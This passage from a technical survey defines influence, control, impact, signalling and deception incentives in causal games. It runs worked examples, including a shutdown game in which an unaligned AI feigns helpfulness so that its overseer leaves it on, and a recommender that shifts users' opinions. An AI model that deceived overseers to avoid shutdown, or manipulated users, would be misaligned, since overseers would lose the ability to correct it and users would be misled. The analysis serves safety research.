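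In other games, a refinement removes an equilibrium without changing whether there is an influence incentive. Hammond and colleagues describe two security agencies that decide at the same time whether to launch a cyberattack on each other. Both attack in one equilibrium and neither does in the other, and only the first is trembling-hand perfect. In both equilibria, neither agency has an incentive to influence the other's choice. When neither attacks, an agency would earn as much by attacking as by holding back, so it has no non-best response. When both attack, an agency would do worse by holding back, but attacking would still be one of its opponent's best responses if it did.

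Trembles also don't rule out either of the two main equilibria of the shutdown game, in which S always helps or never helps. Assuming that an unaligned S mistakenly refuses to help more often than an aligned one supports the first equilibrium, because it justifies shutting down an AI that refuses. Assuming that an unaligned S mistakenly helps more often supports the second, because it justifies shutting down an AI that helps.

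Cho and Kreps, whose signalling game the shutdown game adapts, proposed a stricter test that does separate them. Suppose S never helps, so that an aligned S gets 9 and an unaligned S gets 11. Only an aligned S could gain by helping, since it would get 11 if T left it on, while an unaligned S would get 9 at best. T should therefore conclude that an S that unexpectedly helps is aligned, and leave it on. An aligned S would then do better by helping, so this equilibrium fails the test. The equilibrium in which S always helps passes, because only an unaligned S could gain by refusing.

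Ward and colleagues planned to add two refinements to their analysis, subgame perfection and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The latter also requires players' beliefs to fit the moves they see. For now, anyone applying Definition 4 has to choose a refinement, and the warehouse example shows that the choice can determine the answer.

### Whether the graph is enough

With a single agent, the diagram can at least rule out incentives without all this calculation. Changing the agent's policy can only change its decisions and the variables downstream of them. If no directed path runs from any of its decisions to a variable, changing the policy doesn't change that variable's value in any setting of the exogenous variables, so the agent has no incentive to influence it.

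This no longer works with several players. Suppose Row chooses U or D while Column chooses L or R, and neither sees the other's choice. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Row does better with U whatever Column plays, and Column's best response to U is L, so UL is the only equilibrium. D is not a best response for Row, since it earns 1 instead of 2 when Column plays L. Column's only best response to D is R. Column's move therefore changes from L to R in the comparison profile, so Row has an incentive to influence it.

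The diagram has no path from Row's decision to Column's, because the decisions have arrows only into the payoffs and no arrows leave the payoffs. If somebody secretly forced Row to play D, Column would still play L and Row would get 1. Although Row's *action* cannot affect Column's move, Row's *policy* can, because Column takes that policy into account when choosing its own.

Row also gets 3 in the comparison profile, more than the 2 it gets at equilibrium. The game is a standard example of why a player might want to commit to a move in advance. Row would like Column to expect D, but if Column expected D and played R, Row would do even better by switching to U.

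### Mechanised graphs

Hammond and colleagues developed the mechanised graph, a diagram that includes this missing route. In it, every variable has an extra parent called its mechanism. For a chance or utility node, the mechanism is the node's table of probabilities or payoffs. For a decision node D, it is the player's decision rule, Π_D, which specifies how the player acts at D in each situation.

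Arrows between mechanisms show what players take into account when they choose their rules. These arrows can form loops, since each player's best rule may depend on the others' rules. A player may also have several best responses to the other players' rules, so the model assigns a set of acceptable rules instead of a single one. If each player decides once and best responds, the Nash equilibria are the combinations of rules in which each player's rule is acceptable given the others.

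In the game between Row and Column, there is an arrow from Row's rule to Column's rule, and another from Column's rule to Column's move:

Π_Row → Π_Column → D_Column.

This is the route by which Row's policy influences Column's move. A comparison profile corresponds to a pre-policy intervention on Π_Row.

#### Which arrows belong in the graph

Hammond and colleagues also give a test for which mechanisms matter to a player who best responds. It uses d-separation, a standard way of reading independence from a graph. Two nodes are d-separated, given a set of known nodes, if every path between them is blocked. A known node blocks a path if the path's arrows run through it in one direction or both point away from it. If two arrows on a path point into the same node, the path is blocked unless that node, or something downstream of it, is known.

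Let D be a decision of player i with at least one of i's payoffs downstream. The mechanism of another variable is relevant to Π_D if either of these holds:

- It is not d-separated from i's payoffs downstream of D, given D and everything i observes there.
- It is not d-separated from what i observes at D.

Under the first condition, the mechanism can affect what the player should expect to earn from an action in a given situation. Under the second, it can affect how likely that situation is. This likelihood matters for Nash equilibrium because a best response can include a bad plan only for a situation that never arises.

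Koller and Milch's older notion of strategic relevance uses only the first condition, which makes it suitable for subgame perfection. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two taxis that choose in turn which of two hotels to wait outside. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped, so it can choose well without knowing the first taxi's policy, but the first needs to know how the second will respond. The second taxi's decision is therefore strategically relevant to the first's, but not the reverse. The first taxi can still influence the second through its visible action.

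Row's rule meets the first condition for Column. A path runs from Π_Row through Row's move to Column's payoff, and nothing blocks it, because Column doesn't see the move.

#### What the larger graph can rule out

If each player decides only once, the single-agent result extends to mechanised graphs. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a directed path leads from its decision rule to that variable. Without such a path, the players whose rules affect the variable don't need to take the agent's rule into account, so they can keep their equilibrium policies when the agent deviates and still be best-responding. The variable therefore stays the same in at least one comparison profile, and the "every" clause rules the incentive out. In the shutdown game, no path leads from S's rule to its own type, so S has no incentive to influence its type, whatever the payoffs.

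A graph can also give a more general argument for the case where T observes V. In that case, S's action gives T no further information about T's own payoff, and one can often delete the arrows for such ignorable information before solving a game. Deleting the arrow from S's action to T's decision leaves no path connecting S's rule to T's decision. S then has no incentive to influence that decision under any payoffs with the same arrows, provided T does ignore the useless information.

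But a path doesn't prove that there is an incentive. If Column got 2 instead of 0 when Row plays D and Column plays L, Column would play L whatever it expected Row to do. Row would then have no incentive to influence Column's move, although the graph would be the same. The relevance test has the same limitation. It identifies the mechanisms that could matter for some probabilities and payoffs, but whether they do in a particular game depends on its actual probabilities and payoffs.

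#### Comparing outcomes in a structural causal game

Mechanised graphs show which policies can respond to which, but step 6 may also require comparing the variable's values under the same luck. For this, Hammond and colleagues use structural causal games. They answer a counterfactual question in three steps:

1. Use whatever one has observed to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables, for each equilibrium that fits the observations.
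2. Make the change in question, and work out the players' new rules if they know about it.
3. Calculate the outcome from the new rules and the updated exogenous variables.

The second step does not specify how much of the original equilibrium to keep. Under what they call the simplicity principle, one recomputes every rule. Under the closest possible world principle, one keeps as many of the old rules as possible, including any that the change cannot affect. They mostly use the simplicity principle, and it is also closer to Definition 4, which gives no priority to the other players' old policies.

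### Software and recent work

Software can do part of the checking. In 2021, Hammond and colleagues described PyCID, an open-source Python library for influence diagrams. It could draw multi-agent diagrams and their relevance graphs, which show the strategic dependencies between decisions. It could also find all subgame perfect equilibria in pure policies and detect Pfeffer and Gal's reasoning patterns.

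To find these equilibria, PyCID worked backwards through the subgames and fixed the decisions it had already solved. Where several decisions depended on one another, it converted that part of the game into a tree and passed it to Gambit, an established program for solving games. The computation needed to solve a tree depends on its size, which grows exponentially with the number of variables it branches on. PyCID therefore branched only on decisions and on what players observed when making them. Solving a game in parts never takes more computation than converting all of it into one tree, and often takes exponentially less.

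The 2021 description predates Definition 4, so it includes no test for influence incentives. But one could build much of the procedure from these tools by fixing the agent's policy as a chance node and solving the remaining game. The user would still have to choose which policies to test and check that the solver had found all of the other agents' best responses, including mixed ones, so an equilibrium solver alone cannot prove that an incentive is absent.

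More recent work uses the same graphs to steer groups of agents. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Guiding every agent at once is often impractical, for example with many self-driving cars at a junction, so they asked whether guiding one agent could be enough if the others adapt to it.

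Liu and colleagues give the chosen agent's decision an extra parent, a "pre-decision", which combines the agent's own information with a signal about the desired outcome. This is meant to bring the whole group to a preferred equilibrium when several would complete the main task equally well. They report that the method was effective in a set of simulated environments and in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

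They also used relevance graphs to predict which learning methods would work. When agents coordinate without guidance, their decisions depend on each other in a loop. Agents that each look for a good policy separately can then end up with policies that don't fit together. In the diagrams, guiding either one agent or all of them removes the loop. But a loop doesn't always make a game hard to solve. Row and Column's decisions also form a loop, yet Row can choose U without knowing Column's policy.

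Liu and colleagues' targeted intervention and the influence incentive both rely on the fact that changing one agent's policy can change what the others do. Liu and colleagues look for a new policy that leads the group to a desired outcome, whereas any witness is enough for Definition 4, whatever outcome it leads to.

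## Where the agent's gain enters, and how other incentive concepts treat it

In everyday speech, people have an incentive to do something if they would gain by doing it. Definition 4 requires no such gain. The agent's utility enters only through the condition that the witness not be a best response. In the shirt example, the man's loss had nothing to do with the colour of his shirt, because one policy covered two separate choices. The same can happen when an agent makes a single choice and has only one best option.

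### The robot and the vase

A robot can fetch a cup of coffee, wait, or smash a vase. It gets a utility of 1 for delivering the coffee, and the state of the vase doesn't affect its utility.

| Robot's action | Utility | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee | 1 | Intact |
| Wait | 0 | Intact |
| Smash the vase | 0 | Broken |

With one player, a Nash equilibrium is an optimal policy, and a comparison profile is an alternative policy for that player. The robot's optimal policy is to fetch the coffee. If it smashed the vase, it would earn less and the vase would be broken, so under Definition 4 the robot has an incentive to influence the vase. Yet it leaves the vase alone and would gain nothing by touching it. The repair suggested for the shirt example, which requires the variable to be the same under all the agent's best responses, doesn't help here because fetching the coffee is the only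 best response.

The robot has the same influence incentive whether it is indifferent to the vase, prefers it intact or prefers it broken. If it loses 1 when the vase breaks, it still fetches the coffee, and smashing the vase is still a witness. If it gains 2 when the vase breaks, it smashes the vase, and fetching the coffee becomes the witness.

### What the definition requires of a single agent

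The robots are instances of a general result, which a short argument establishes. A single agent has an influence incentive over W exactly when two conditions hold:

- At least one of its policies is suboptimal, so it has something at stake.
- At least one of its policies, optimal or not, gives W a different distribution from the one W has at equilibrium.

Any witness meets both conditions, so they are necessary. To see that they are also sufficient, let π be the optimal policy that the agent plays, τ a policy that changes W, and β a suboptimal policy. If τ is suboptimal, it is a witness. If τ is optimal, the agent can toss a biased coin before acting, then follow β with a small probability λ and τ otherwise. Its expected utility is

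(1 − λ)·EU(τ) + λ·EU(β),

which is below the maximum whenever λ is above 0. The probability that W takes a particular value w is

(1 − λ)·Pr_τ(W = w) + λ·Pr_β(W = w),

which approaches Pr_τ(W = w) as λ shrinks. Since W has a different distribution under τ than under π, it also has a different distribution under the mixture if λ is small enough. The mixture is therefore suboptimal and changes W, which makes it a witness.

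For example, suppose the robot can no longer smash the vase on purpose, but can reach the coffee either by going round the vase or by driving through it. Both routes earn 1, and waiting earns 0. No pure policy is a witness, because driving through the vase ties for best and waiting leaves the vase intact. But a mixed policy can be a witness. If the robot drives through the vase half the time and waits otherwise, it earns a suboptimal 0.5 and breaks the vase half the time.

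If an agent with several decisions cannot remember the coin toss from one decision to the next, it can mix τ and β separately at each decision. Its expected utility is then a polynomial in λ that equals the maximum at λ = 0 and is lower at λ = 1, so the polynomial reaches the maximum at only finitely many values of λ. A small enough λ therefore still gives a witness. The argument also works for comparisons of W's values instead of its distributions, at least when the agent can remember the coin toss, because the agent still follows τ with probability 1 − λ.

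The result implies that a lone agent's influence incentives don't depend on which optimal policy it plays. If W's distribution varies across policies, then whichever optimal policy the agent plays, some other policy gives W a different distribution. More importantly, the result shows that the definition is easy to satisfy, since almost every agent has something at stake and therefore has an influence incentive over everything it can affect.

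### The same result in games

Other players make little difference to this if λ is small, even though they can adapt to the mixture. Take a two-player game in which player i has a policy τ that changes W's distribution however the other player best responds to it. Suppose τ is a best response to the other player's equilibrium policy, so it isn't a witness. If player i also has a policy β that isn't a best response to that equilibrium policy, it can again follow β with small probability λ and τ otherwise. Against the other player's equilibrium policy, this mixture gives player i a lower payoff than τ does.

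If the mixture is close enough to τ, every pure policy that is suboptimal for the other player against τ is also suboptimal against the mixture. The other player's best responses to the mixture are therefore all best responses to τ. The best responses to τ form a closed set, and W differs from its equilibrium distribution under every one of them, so the difference is always at least some fixed positive amount. If β has a small enough probability in the mixture, it cannot remove this difference, so the mixture is a witness.

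In the previous section's example, the parent used this method by adding to the kitchen policy a small chance of hiding the present in the inconvenient chest.

In a two-player game, the "non-best response" clause requires only that the agent have some worse policy available. It doesn't restrict how the agent changes W.

The shutdown game shows how much this matters. Remove the part of S's payoff that depends on staying on, so that

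U_S = V·D_S and U_T = V·D_T.

S is now indifferent to whether T leaves it on. S follows its type, T copies S's action, and each gets 1. T leaves S on half the time.

Suppose instead that an aligned S always helped and an unaligned S helped half the time. S would earn 0.5, so this is not a best response. An S that helped would be aligned with probability 2/3, and an S that refused would certainly be unaligned, so T's only best response would still be to copy. T would then leave S on 75% of the time. S therefore has an influence incentive over T's decision, as in the original game, even though S has no interest in that decision. The verdict in the original game is reasonable, but S's desire to stay on does not produce it.

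### Value of control

Value of control, the older measure from decision analysis, does depend on what the agent would gain. It is the increase in the agent's best achievable expected utility if the agent could also choose how a variable X behaves:

max over π and g of EU(π, with X following g) − max over π of EU(π).

Here g is any new rule that sets X based on X's parents. The agent can choose a new policy to go with g.

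A rule can do more than fix X at one value. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who reads a weather forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn. He might value control over the forecast because he could make it more accurate, whereas fixing it permanently at "rain" would make it useless. He might also value control over the weather or the grass, but not over whether his newspaper arrives. He can see whether it has arrived before he decides, but that tells him nothing useful about the lawn.

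Decision analysts have a separate term, the "value of Do", for the gain from forcing a variable to take one particular value. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues note in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) that the value of Do can be zero when the value of control is positive.

The graph can rule out a positive value of control. One first deletes the information arrows that give an agent no useful information, such as the arrow from the newspaper to Mr Jones's decision. If no directed path then leads from X to the agent's utility, X has no value of control. For example, the vase has no value of control for the robot that ignores it, because no arrow connects the vase to the robot's payoff.

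But value of control does not depend on whether the agent can affect X. Mr Jones cannot change the weather, however useful that would be. Partly for this reason, the 2019 paper called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive" and reserved the word "control" for variables that the agent can influence.

The measure also misses variables that already have the values the agent wants. The robot that loses 1 when the vase breaks gets 1 by fetching the coffee and leaving the vase intact. Direct control over the vase would add nothing, so the value of control is zero, even though the robot takes care not to break it. The problem is milder in the original shutdown game, where S expects 10 at equilibrium. If S could set T's decision directly, it would stay on and follow its type, which would earn it 11. The value of control is therefore only 1, even though T's decision makes a difference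 of 20 to S.

### Instrumental control incentives

Carey and colleagues define their control incentive with the nested values introduced earlier. U_{X_d} is the agent's utility if its actual action stayed the same but X took the value it would have under action d.

In their 2020 definition, an agent has a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π, there is some situation that can arise and some alternative action d for which

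E_π[U_{X_d} | situation] ≠ E_π[U | situation].

Everitt and colleagues explain the instrumental control incentive, as it is now called, by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy would change the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

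The robot that ignores the vase has no instrumental control incentive on the vase. If the robot fetched the coffee as usual but the vase ended up broken, as it would have if the robot had smashed it, the robot would still get 1. For the robot that loses 1 when the vase breaks, the same change lowers utility from 1 to 0, so that robot has the incentive. The robot that gains 2 when the vase breaks also has the incentive, because it would get nothing if it smashed the vase but the vase stayed intact.

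The graphical test follows from the definition. An instrumental control incentive on X is possible only if a directed path leads from the decision to X and on to the agent's utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change X or the change cannot reach the utility. Conversely, any graph with such a path allows the incentive. To prove this, Carey builds a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and every later variable on the path copies the one before it. The agent's best choice is 1, and resetting X to the value it would have had under 0 reduces the utility to 0.

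#### An incentive without anything at stake

The robot that ignores the vase has an influence incentive over it but no instrumental control incentive. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a shopper can buy a voucher for exactly what it is worth. Let D be 1 if the shopper buys it and 0 if not, and let X be 1 if the shopper ends up with a voucher. Then

X = D and U = X − D.

The shopper's utility is always 0, so every policy is a best response and there is no influence incentive over anything, including the voucher.

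The shopper does, however, have an instrumental control incentive on the voucher. If the shopper doesn't buy it, X_1 is a voucher that arrives without payment, and the utility is 1 − 0 = 1 instead of 0. If the shopper buys it, X_0 means paying and getting nothing, and the utility is 0 − 1 = −1 instead of 0. A shopper who buys with probability *p* would gain 1 − *p* on average from always having the voucher and lose *p* from never having it, and these can't both be zero. Buying affects the shopper's utility through the voucher, but the price cancels this effect.

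The order of the clauses matters in this example. The 2020 definition first fixes an optimal policy and then requires that an alternative action d exist, which may differ between policies. Carey's later version uses d without introducing it. If a single d had to work for every optimal policy, the incentive on the voucher would disappear, because "buy" changes nothing for a shopper who always buys and "don't buy" changes nothing for one who never does.

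Neither incentive therefore implies the other, but the voucher example works only because the voucher is worth exactly its price. If it were worth slightly more or less, one choice would be better than the other and there would be an influence incentive. For a single decision, an instrumental control incentive always comes with an influence incentive when some choices are better than others, provided one compares values under shared randomness. If changing X to X_d can affect the agent's utility, then X_d must sometimes differ from X. A policy that chooses d in those cases therefore changes X, and the influence incentive follows by the mixing argument.

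#### Costs count too

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on X without gaining from its effect on X. Suppose that fetching the coffee drains the robot's battery. The robot gets 3 for the coffee and loses 1 if the battery runs down, so it gets 2 for fetching and 0 for waiting. If it fetched the coffee but the battery stayed as full as if it had waited, it would get 3. Because 3 differs from 2, the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the battery. Yet draining the battery is a side effect that lowers the robot's payoff and doesn't help it get the coffee.

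The cause is the ≠ sign, which treats gains and losses alike. One could instead require that the agent lose utility if X took the value X_d:

E_π[U_{X_d} | situation] < E_π[U | situation].

Under this stricter condition, the battery would no longer count, but the vase would still count for both robots that care about it. The voucher wouldn't count either, because a shopper who never buys it loses nothing by getting it free. The condition is closer to the everyday sense of an incentive, but it isn't part of the published definition.

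### Impact incentives

Sometimes an analyst wants to know about effects that don't benefit the agent. If the only route to the coffee leads through the vase, the robot breaks the vase every time. The vase's owner would want a warning, but the robot has no instrumental control incentive on the vase because its payoff depends only on the coffee.

Carey's thesis therefore introduces the impact incentive, which covers an agent's effect on a variable W whether or not the effect helps the agent. The analyst chooses a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance between values of W, and a threshold *c* > 0. The agent has an incentive to impact W if, under every optimal policy, W differs from its value under π′ by more than *c* in some setting of the exogenous variables. If the baseline is to wait, the robot that has to drive through the vase has an incentive to impact it, but the robot with a clear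 route doesn't.

The printed definition of an impact incentive applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision. This must be a slip, because no policy can change such a variable, and Carey's own graphical test requires the opposite. Under this test, a graph allows an impact incentive on W exactly when both W and some utility node are downstream of the decision. W need not lie on a path from the decision to the utility. In the proof that the incentive is possible, separate paths can carry the decision's value to W and to the utility, so an agent that chooses 1 to raise its utility also changes W, compared with a baseline of always choosing 0.

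For a single agent, the influence incentive has the same graphical test, because an agent with no path to a utility node has nothing to gain. If both paths exist, the model from Carey's proof also produces an influence incentive.

Within a particular model, however, the impact incentive is stricter. Its baseline can never be an optimal policy, because the agent could then play the baseline and the distance would be zero. Any impact incentive therefore implies an influence incentive, but the reverse does not hold. In the shirt example, the man has an influence incentive over the colour under Definition 4, but no incentive to impact it under any baseline, because he could wear the baseline colour to work and still act optimally.

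Because of this strictness, the absence of an impact incentive does not guarantee that the vase will survive. If the robot can reach the coffee equally well by going round the vase or driving through it, it has no impact incentive relative to waiting, since one of its optimal policies leaves the vase intact. But it may well drive through the vase.

The threshold and distance measure are useful additions to Definition 4, because an analyst can set *c* high enough to ignore small impacts.

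#### Two ways to redesign an agent

The difference between the concepts matters when designers want an agent not to influence something. Carey's example is a system that recommends posts to a user to maximize clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an instrumental control incentive on the opinions. For instance, it might recommend posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict.

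Designers could reward the system for the clicks it would have received if the user had seen only inert posts, which don't change opinions, before choosing what to click on. This removes the path from the decision through the user's actual opinions to the system's utility, and with it the instrumental control incentive. The system's posts could still change those opinions as a side effect, because persuasive videos might be popular even with users whose opinions have not yet changed.

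The alternative is to add a penalty to the system's objective based on how far opinions move from a baseline. This can limit the system's impact, but it also creates a new path from opinions to utility, which gives the system an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The system will try to keep them close to the baseline, even against other influences. Carey suggests this could be appropriate if designers want the system to resist political extremism from the people who write the posts.

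Both methods require knowing what the user would have thought under different circumstances, which nobody can observe directly. For the penalty, Carey gets around this by comparing the distribution of opinions under the system's policy with the distribution under the baseline, both of which an experiment can measure. This comparison has the same drawback seen earlier with the hidden coin and its display.

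### Using the single-agent concepts in games

Carey's main definitions are for one agent with one decision. The obvious way to apply them in a game is to fix the other players' policies and treat their decisions as chance nodes. In the original shutdown game, with T's policy fixed at copying, a path runs from S's action through T's decision to S's utility. If S helped but T acted as if it had refused, an aligned S would get −9 instead of 11 and an unaligned S would get −11 instead of 9. S therefore has an instrumental control incentive on T's decision. In the version where S doesn't care about staying on, no arrow leads from T's decision to S's utility, so the incentive disappears. Unlike Definition 4, this test distinguishes the two games.

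Everitt and colleagues caution that assuming fixed policies is not always suitable. Value of control and instrumental control incentives involve hypothetical changes to the environment, and other players might react to these changes. Everitt and colleagues say the single-decision test applies when no other mechanism adapts to the change.

An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, illustrates the problem. The actor chooses actions, and the critic gives each action a score. The actor's payoff is this score, while the critic's payoff depends on how well its scores predict the actual reward. The actor's action changes the state of the environment, which affects the reward. But no path leads from the state to the actor's payoff, so the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. In practice, it still acts as if it were trying to control the state, because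 the critic has learned which actions lead to reward.

Under Definition 4, the actor does have an incentive to influence the state. If the scores differ, choosing a lower-scoring action is a non-best response, and the actor can change the state by choosing such an action, whatever the critic does. But under this definition, the actor would have the same incentive over a vase that affected neither the reward nor the scores.

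Even without a second player, whether a system has an instrumental control incentive can depend on how an analyst draws the graph. Carey describes a learning system that picks actions by their predicted reward. If the analyst treats the whole system as an agent whose utility is the actual reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the next state. If only the part that maximises the prediction counts as the agent, the next state is no longer on the path to its utility, so it has no such incentive. An impact incentive on the next state is possible under both descriptions. The system behaves identically under both, and any harmful effect on the state could be just as finely tuned to its objective.

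Holding other decisions fixed also requires choosing which policies to fix, even when one agent makes all the decisions. In another of Carey's examples, an agent must enter 9 twice to open a combination lock. If it enters 9 first, it has an instrumental control incentive at the second step. If it enters 8 first, it has no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever it does next. Carey therefore distinguishes between incentives that exist for all optimal policies and those that exist for at least one. He also defines both versions for the set of all policies, including bad ones. The same choice arises when a game has multiple equilibria.

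### Comparing the verdicts

The table compares the four concepts. T's policy is fixed at copying in every column except the one for the influence incentive. The variable is the vase, the voucher or T's decision, and the threshold for an impact incentive is low enough that any change counts.

| Example | Influence incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
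| Robot that ignores the vase and has a clear route | Yes | 0 | No | Only if the baseline sometimes smashes the vase |
| Voucher, X = D and U = X − D | No | 1 | Yes | No, for any baseline |
| Original shutdown game | Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes, unless the baseline is always to help |
| Shutdown game where S doesn't care about staying on | Yes | 0 | No | Yes, unless the baseline is to follow its type |

The last column suggests a way to change Definition 4, which allows any non-best response to serve as a witness. An analyst could instead specify one baseline policy in advance and ask whether W would have been different under that policy, with the other players still adapting to it. The robot would no longer have an influence incentive over the vase if the baseline were to wait, because the vase stays intact either way, but it would keep the incentive if the baseline were to smash the vase. Each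 claim about an influence incentive would therefore have to state its baseline policy.

Doing nothing works badly as a baseline in the original shutdown game. The closest option is never to help, which fails as a witness because T could still leave S on every time. S would then have no influence incentive over T's decision. If T's policy were fixed at copying, the same baseline would make T shut S down every time, and S would have the incentive. If the baseline is instead to help only when aligned, T shuts down an unaligned S whether or not T adapts.

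That baseline fits the game because it describes how S would behave if it weren't trying to affect T's decision. An analyst must understand the players well to identify such a policy, and some games may have several reasonable candidates. If the chosen baseline is also a best response, the analyst must decide whether it counts. For a shopper who buys the voucher, a baseline of not buying changes X but leaves the shopper no worse off, so the incentive exists only if the analyst drops the "non-best response" clause.

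Adding a baseline doesn't make the agent's gain part of the definition, however. When the only route to the coffee goes through the vase, the robot still has an influence incentive over the vase relative to waiting, although breaking it adds nothing to the robot's utility. In the shutdown game where S doesn't care about staying on, S still has an influence incentive over T's decision relative to a baseline of helping half the time when unaligned. Excluding these cases requires a condition on how W affects the agent's utility, such as the one in the definition of an instrumental control incentive.

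## Signalling, deception and manipulation defined from influence

Almost every agent with something at stake has an influence incentive over everything it can affect, so an influence incentive alone is not enough to identify deception. Ward and colleagues add conditions about information. They want to describe how one player changes another's beliefs, but influence models have variables only for what players observe and do, not for what they believe. They therefore use behaviour instead, comparing what a player T does with what T would do if it could observe a variable V.

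Earlier game theorists mostly studied deception in games designed for that purpose. In a "deception game", for instance, one player can distort a signal to an opponent whose interests are exactly opposite, and does best by distorting it until it carries no information. Definitions based on influence incentives apply to any game that one can write as an influence model.

### Signalling incentives

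At an equilibrium, S has an incentive to signal V to T if T has some decision D_T for which both of these hold:

- S has an incentive to influence D_T at that equilibrium.
- If one adds an arrow from V to D_T, so that T observes V, S has no incentive to influence D_T at any equilibrium of the new game.

V must not be downstream of D_T, because the new arrow would then create a loop.

The shutdown game meets both conditions, because S's incentive to influence T's decision disappears once T can observe the AI's type.

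"Signal" is a slightly odd word here, since an S that always helps tells T nothing. Ward and colleagues point out that their definition also covers an incentive *not* to signal something. The definition requires that S's influence depend on T's ignorance of V, whether S uses that influence to inform T or to keep T uninformed. S also has a signalling incentive in the version of the game where it doesn't care about staying on and its action does reveal its type.

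Nobody can therefore have an incentive to signal V to a player who already observes V at every decision. Adding the arrow would change nothing, so S would have to both have and lack an influence incentive in the same game.

#### When influence has two routes

The requirement that *all* of S's influence disappear is strict. Ward and colleagues adopt it because S might influence T both by signalling and in some other way, and they see no clear way to separate the two without modelling beliefs. The drawback is that an irrelevant option can hide a signalling incentive.

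Suppose S has a third action in the shutdown game, bribing T. A bribe lowers S's payoff by 30 and raises T's by 3 if T then leaves S on. S's payoff from bribing is 10·D_T − 30, which is at most −20. Helping gives S at least −11, so S never bribes. S can still always help while T copies.

Now let T observe the type. If S always bribed, T would leave S on every time, because T would get 4 instead of −1 with an aligned S and 2 instead of 1 with an unaligned S. Without a bribe, T would shut down an unaligned S. Always bribing is therefore a witness for an influence incentive even when T observes V, so S no longer has a signalling incentive. Yet when the type is hidden, an unaligned S still helps only because T can't tell which type it is.

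A possible repair is to test witnesses one at a time, requiring only that some policy changes T's decision in the original game and stops changing it once T observes V. The policy of helping only when aligned would pass this test whether or not S could offer bribes.

### Deception incentives

S has an incentive to deceive T about V if S has an incentive to signal V to some decision D_T, and T would act differently at D_T if it observed V. The second condition means that the equilibrium value of D_T differs from its value under every best response T could make if it observed V while the other agents kept their equilibrium policies.

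In the shutdown game's main equilibrium, T always leaves S on. If T observed S's type and S still helped every time, T would shut down an unaligned S. S therefore has an incentive to deceive T about its type. In the version where S doesn't care about staying on, T already acts as if it observed S's type, so S has a signalling incentive but no deception incentive.

T's two decisions differ only when S is unaligned. An aligned S that helps misleads nobody, but under the definition S as a whole has the incentive, because an equilibrium policy covers both types. S also has an incentive to deceive T in the equilibrium where S never helps and T leaves it on when it refuses. T's only mistake there is again to leave an unaligned S on.

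The 2022 definition does not refer to beliefs or intentions. Ward and colleagues regard this as suitable for AI systems, since people disagree about whether such systems have either. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) later gave a new definition that includes both. The 2022 definition covers false statements, lies of omission, and the revealing/denying game, where S withholds a report that it has never read.

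### Truthful policies

A policy for S *truthfully signals* V to D_T if T acts as though it had observed V, whichever best responses the other players choose. For each combination of those responses, T's decision must equal the one it would make under at least one of its best responses if it observed V and everyone else's policies stayed fixed.

In the shutdown game, helping only when aligned and helping only when *unaligned* are both truthful, because they reveal S's type equally clearly. Truthfulness in this sense doesn't depend on what S's actions conventionally mean, so a listener who knows that someone always lies can learn as much from them as from an honest person.

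These are S's only truthful policies in the game. If an aligned S always helped and an unaligned S helped half the time, T would still copy, and would wrongly leave some unaligned AIs on because S's behaviour only partly reveals its type.

Ward and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty, following Owain Evans and others. A truthful agent accurately signals the facts, while an honest agent accurately signals its own beliefs. A definition of deception based on honesty would exclude the revealing/denying game, because S does not observe the report and so has no observation to misrepresent. But it would give weaker protection, because a system could manipulate its own beliefs and remain honest.

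#### The equivalence theorem

A truthful equilibrium policy rules out a deception incentive, because T acts as though it had observed V whenever the other agents best-respond to that policy, as they do in equilibrium.

The converse needs more. Ward and colleagues' first theorem states that in a two-player game where S has an incentive to signal V, S has an incentive to deceive T about V *if and only if* its equilibrium policy is not truthful. For a T with one decision, the proof of the remaining direction goes as follows:

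1. Suppose S has a signalling incentive but no deception incentive. Then T has some best response when observing V that leads to the same decision as at equilibrium.
2. The same decision gives T the same utility, so observing V is worth nothing to T against S's policy.
3. All of T's best responses in the original game earn this same utility. They therefore remain best responses when T observes V.
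4. Whichever of them T plays, it acts as it could have acted if it had observed V. S's policy is therefore truthful.

In a two-player game, one can therefore define a deception incentive as a signalling incentive plus an untruthful policy, which makes deception a failure to signal the truth.

Step 2 works only if "the same decision" means the same value in every setting of the exogenous variables, not just the same distribution. In another equilibrium of the shutdown game, S always helps, and T leaves S on half the time after help and never after a refusal. Helping is best for both types, since an aligned S expects 1 from helping and −11 from refusing, and an unaligned S expects −1 and −9. If T observed the type, it would also leave S on half the time, but its expected utility would be 1 instead of 0.

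If we compare distributions, S has no deception incentive in this equilibrium. But S has a signalling incentive, because it could raise its chance of staying on to 3/4 by always helping when aligned and helping half the time when not. Its policy is also not truthful, because T could best respond by leaving it on every time. The theorem would therefore be false. If we compare values instead, T's coin toss disagrees with S's type half the time, so S has a deception incentive and the theorem holds.

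#### Why it fails with three players

The theorem doesn't extend to larger games because a truthful policy, by definition, has to work however the other players best respond, whereas a deception incentive depends only on what they do at equilibrium. Ward and colleagues give this reason without an example, but one is easy to construct.

Suppose S knows how a fair coin landed and writes "heads" or "tails" in a letter. A messenger, who is paid the same either way, delivers the letter or throws it away. T then guesses the result, and S and T each get 1 if the guess is right. At one equilibrium, S writes the truth, the messenger delivers the letter and T believes it.

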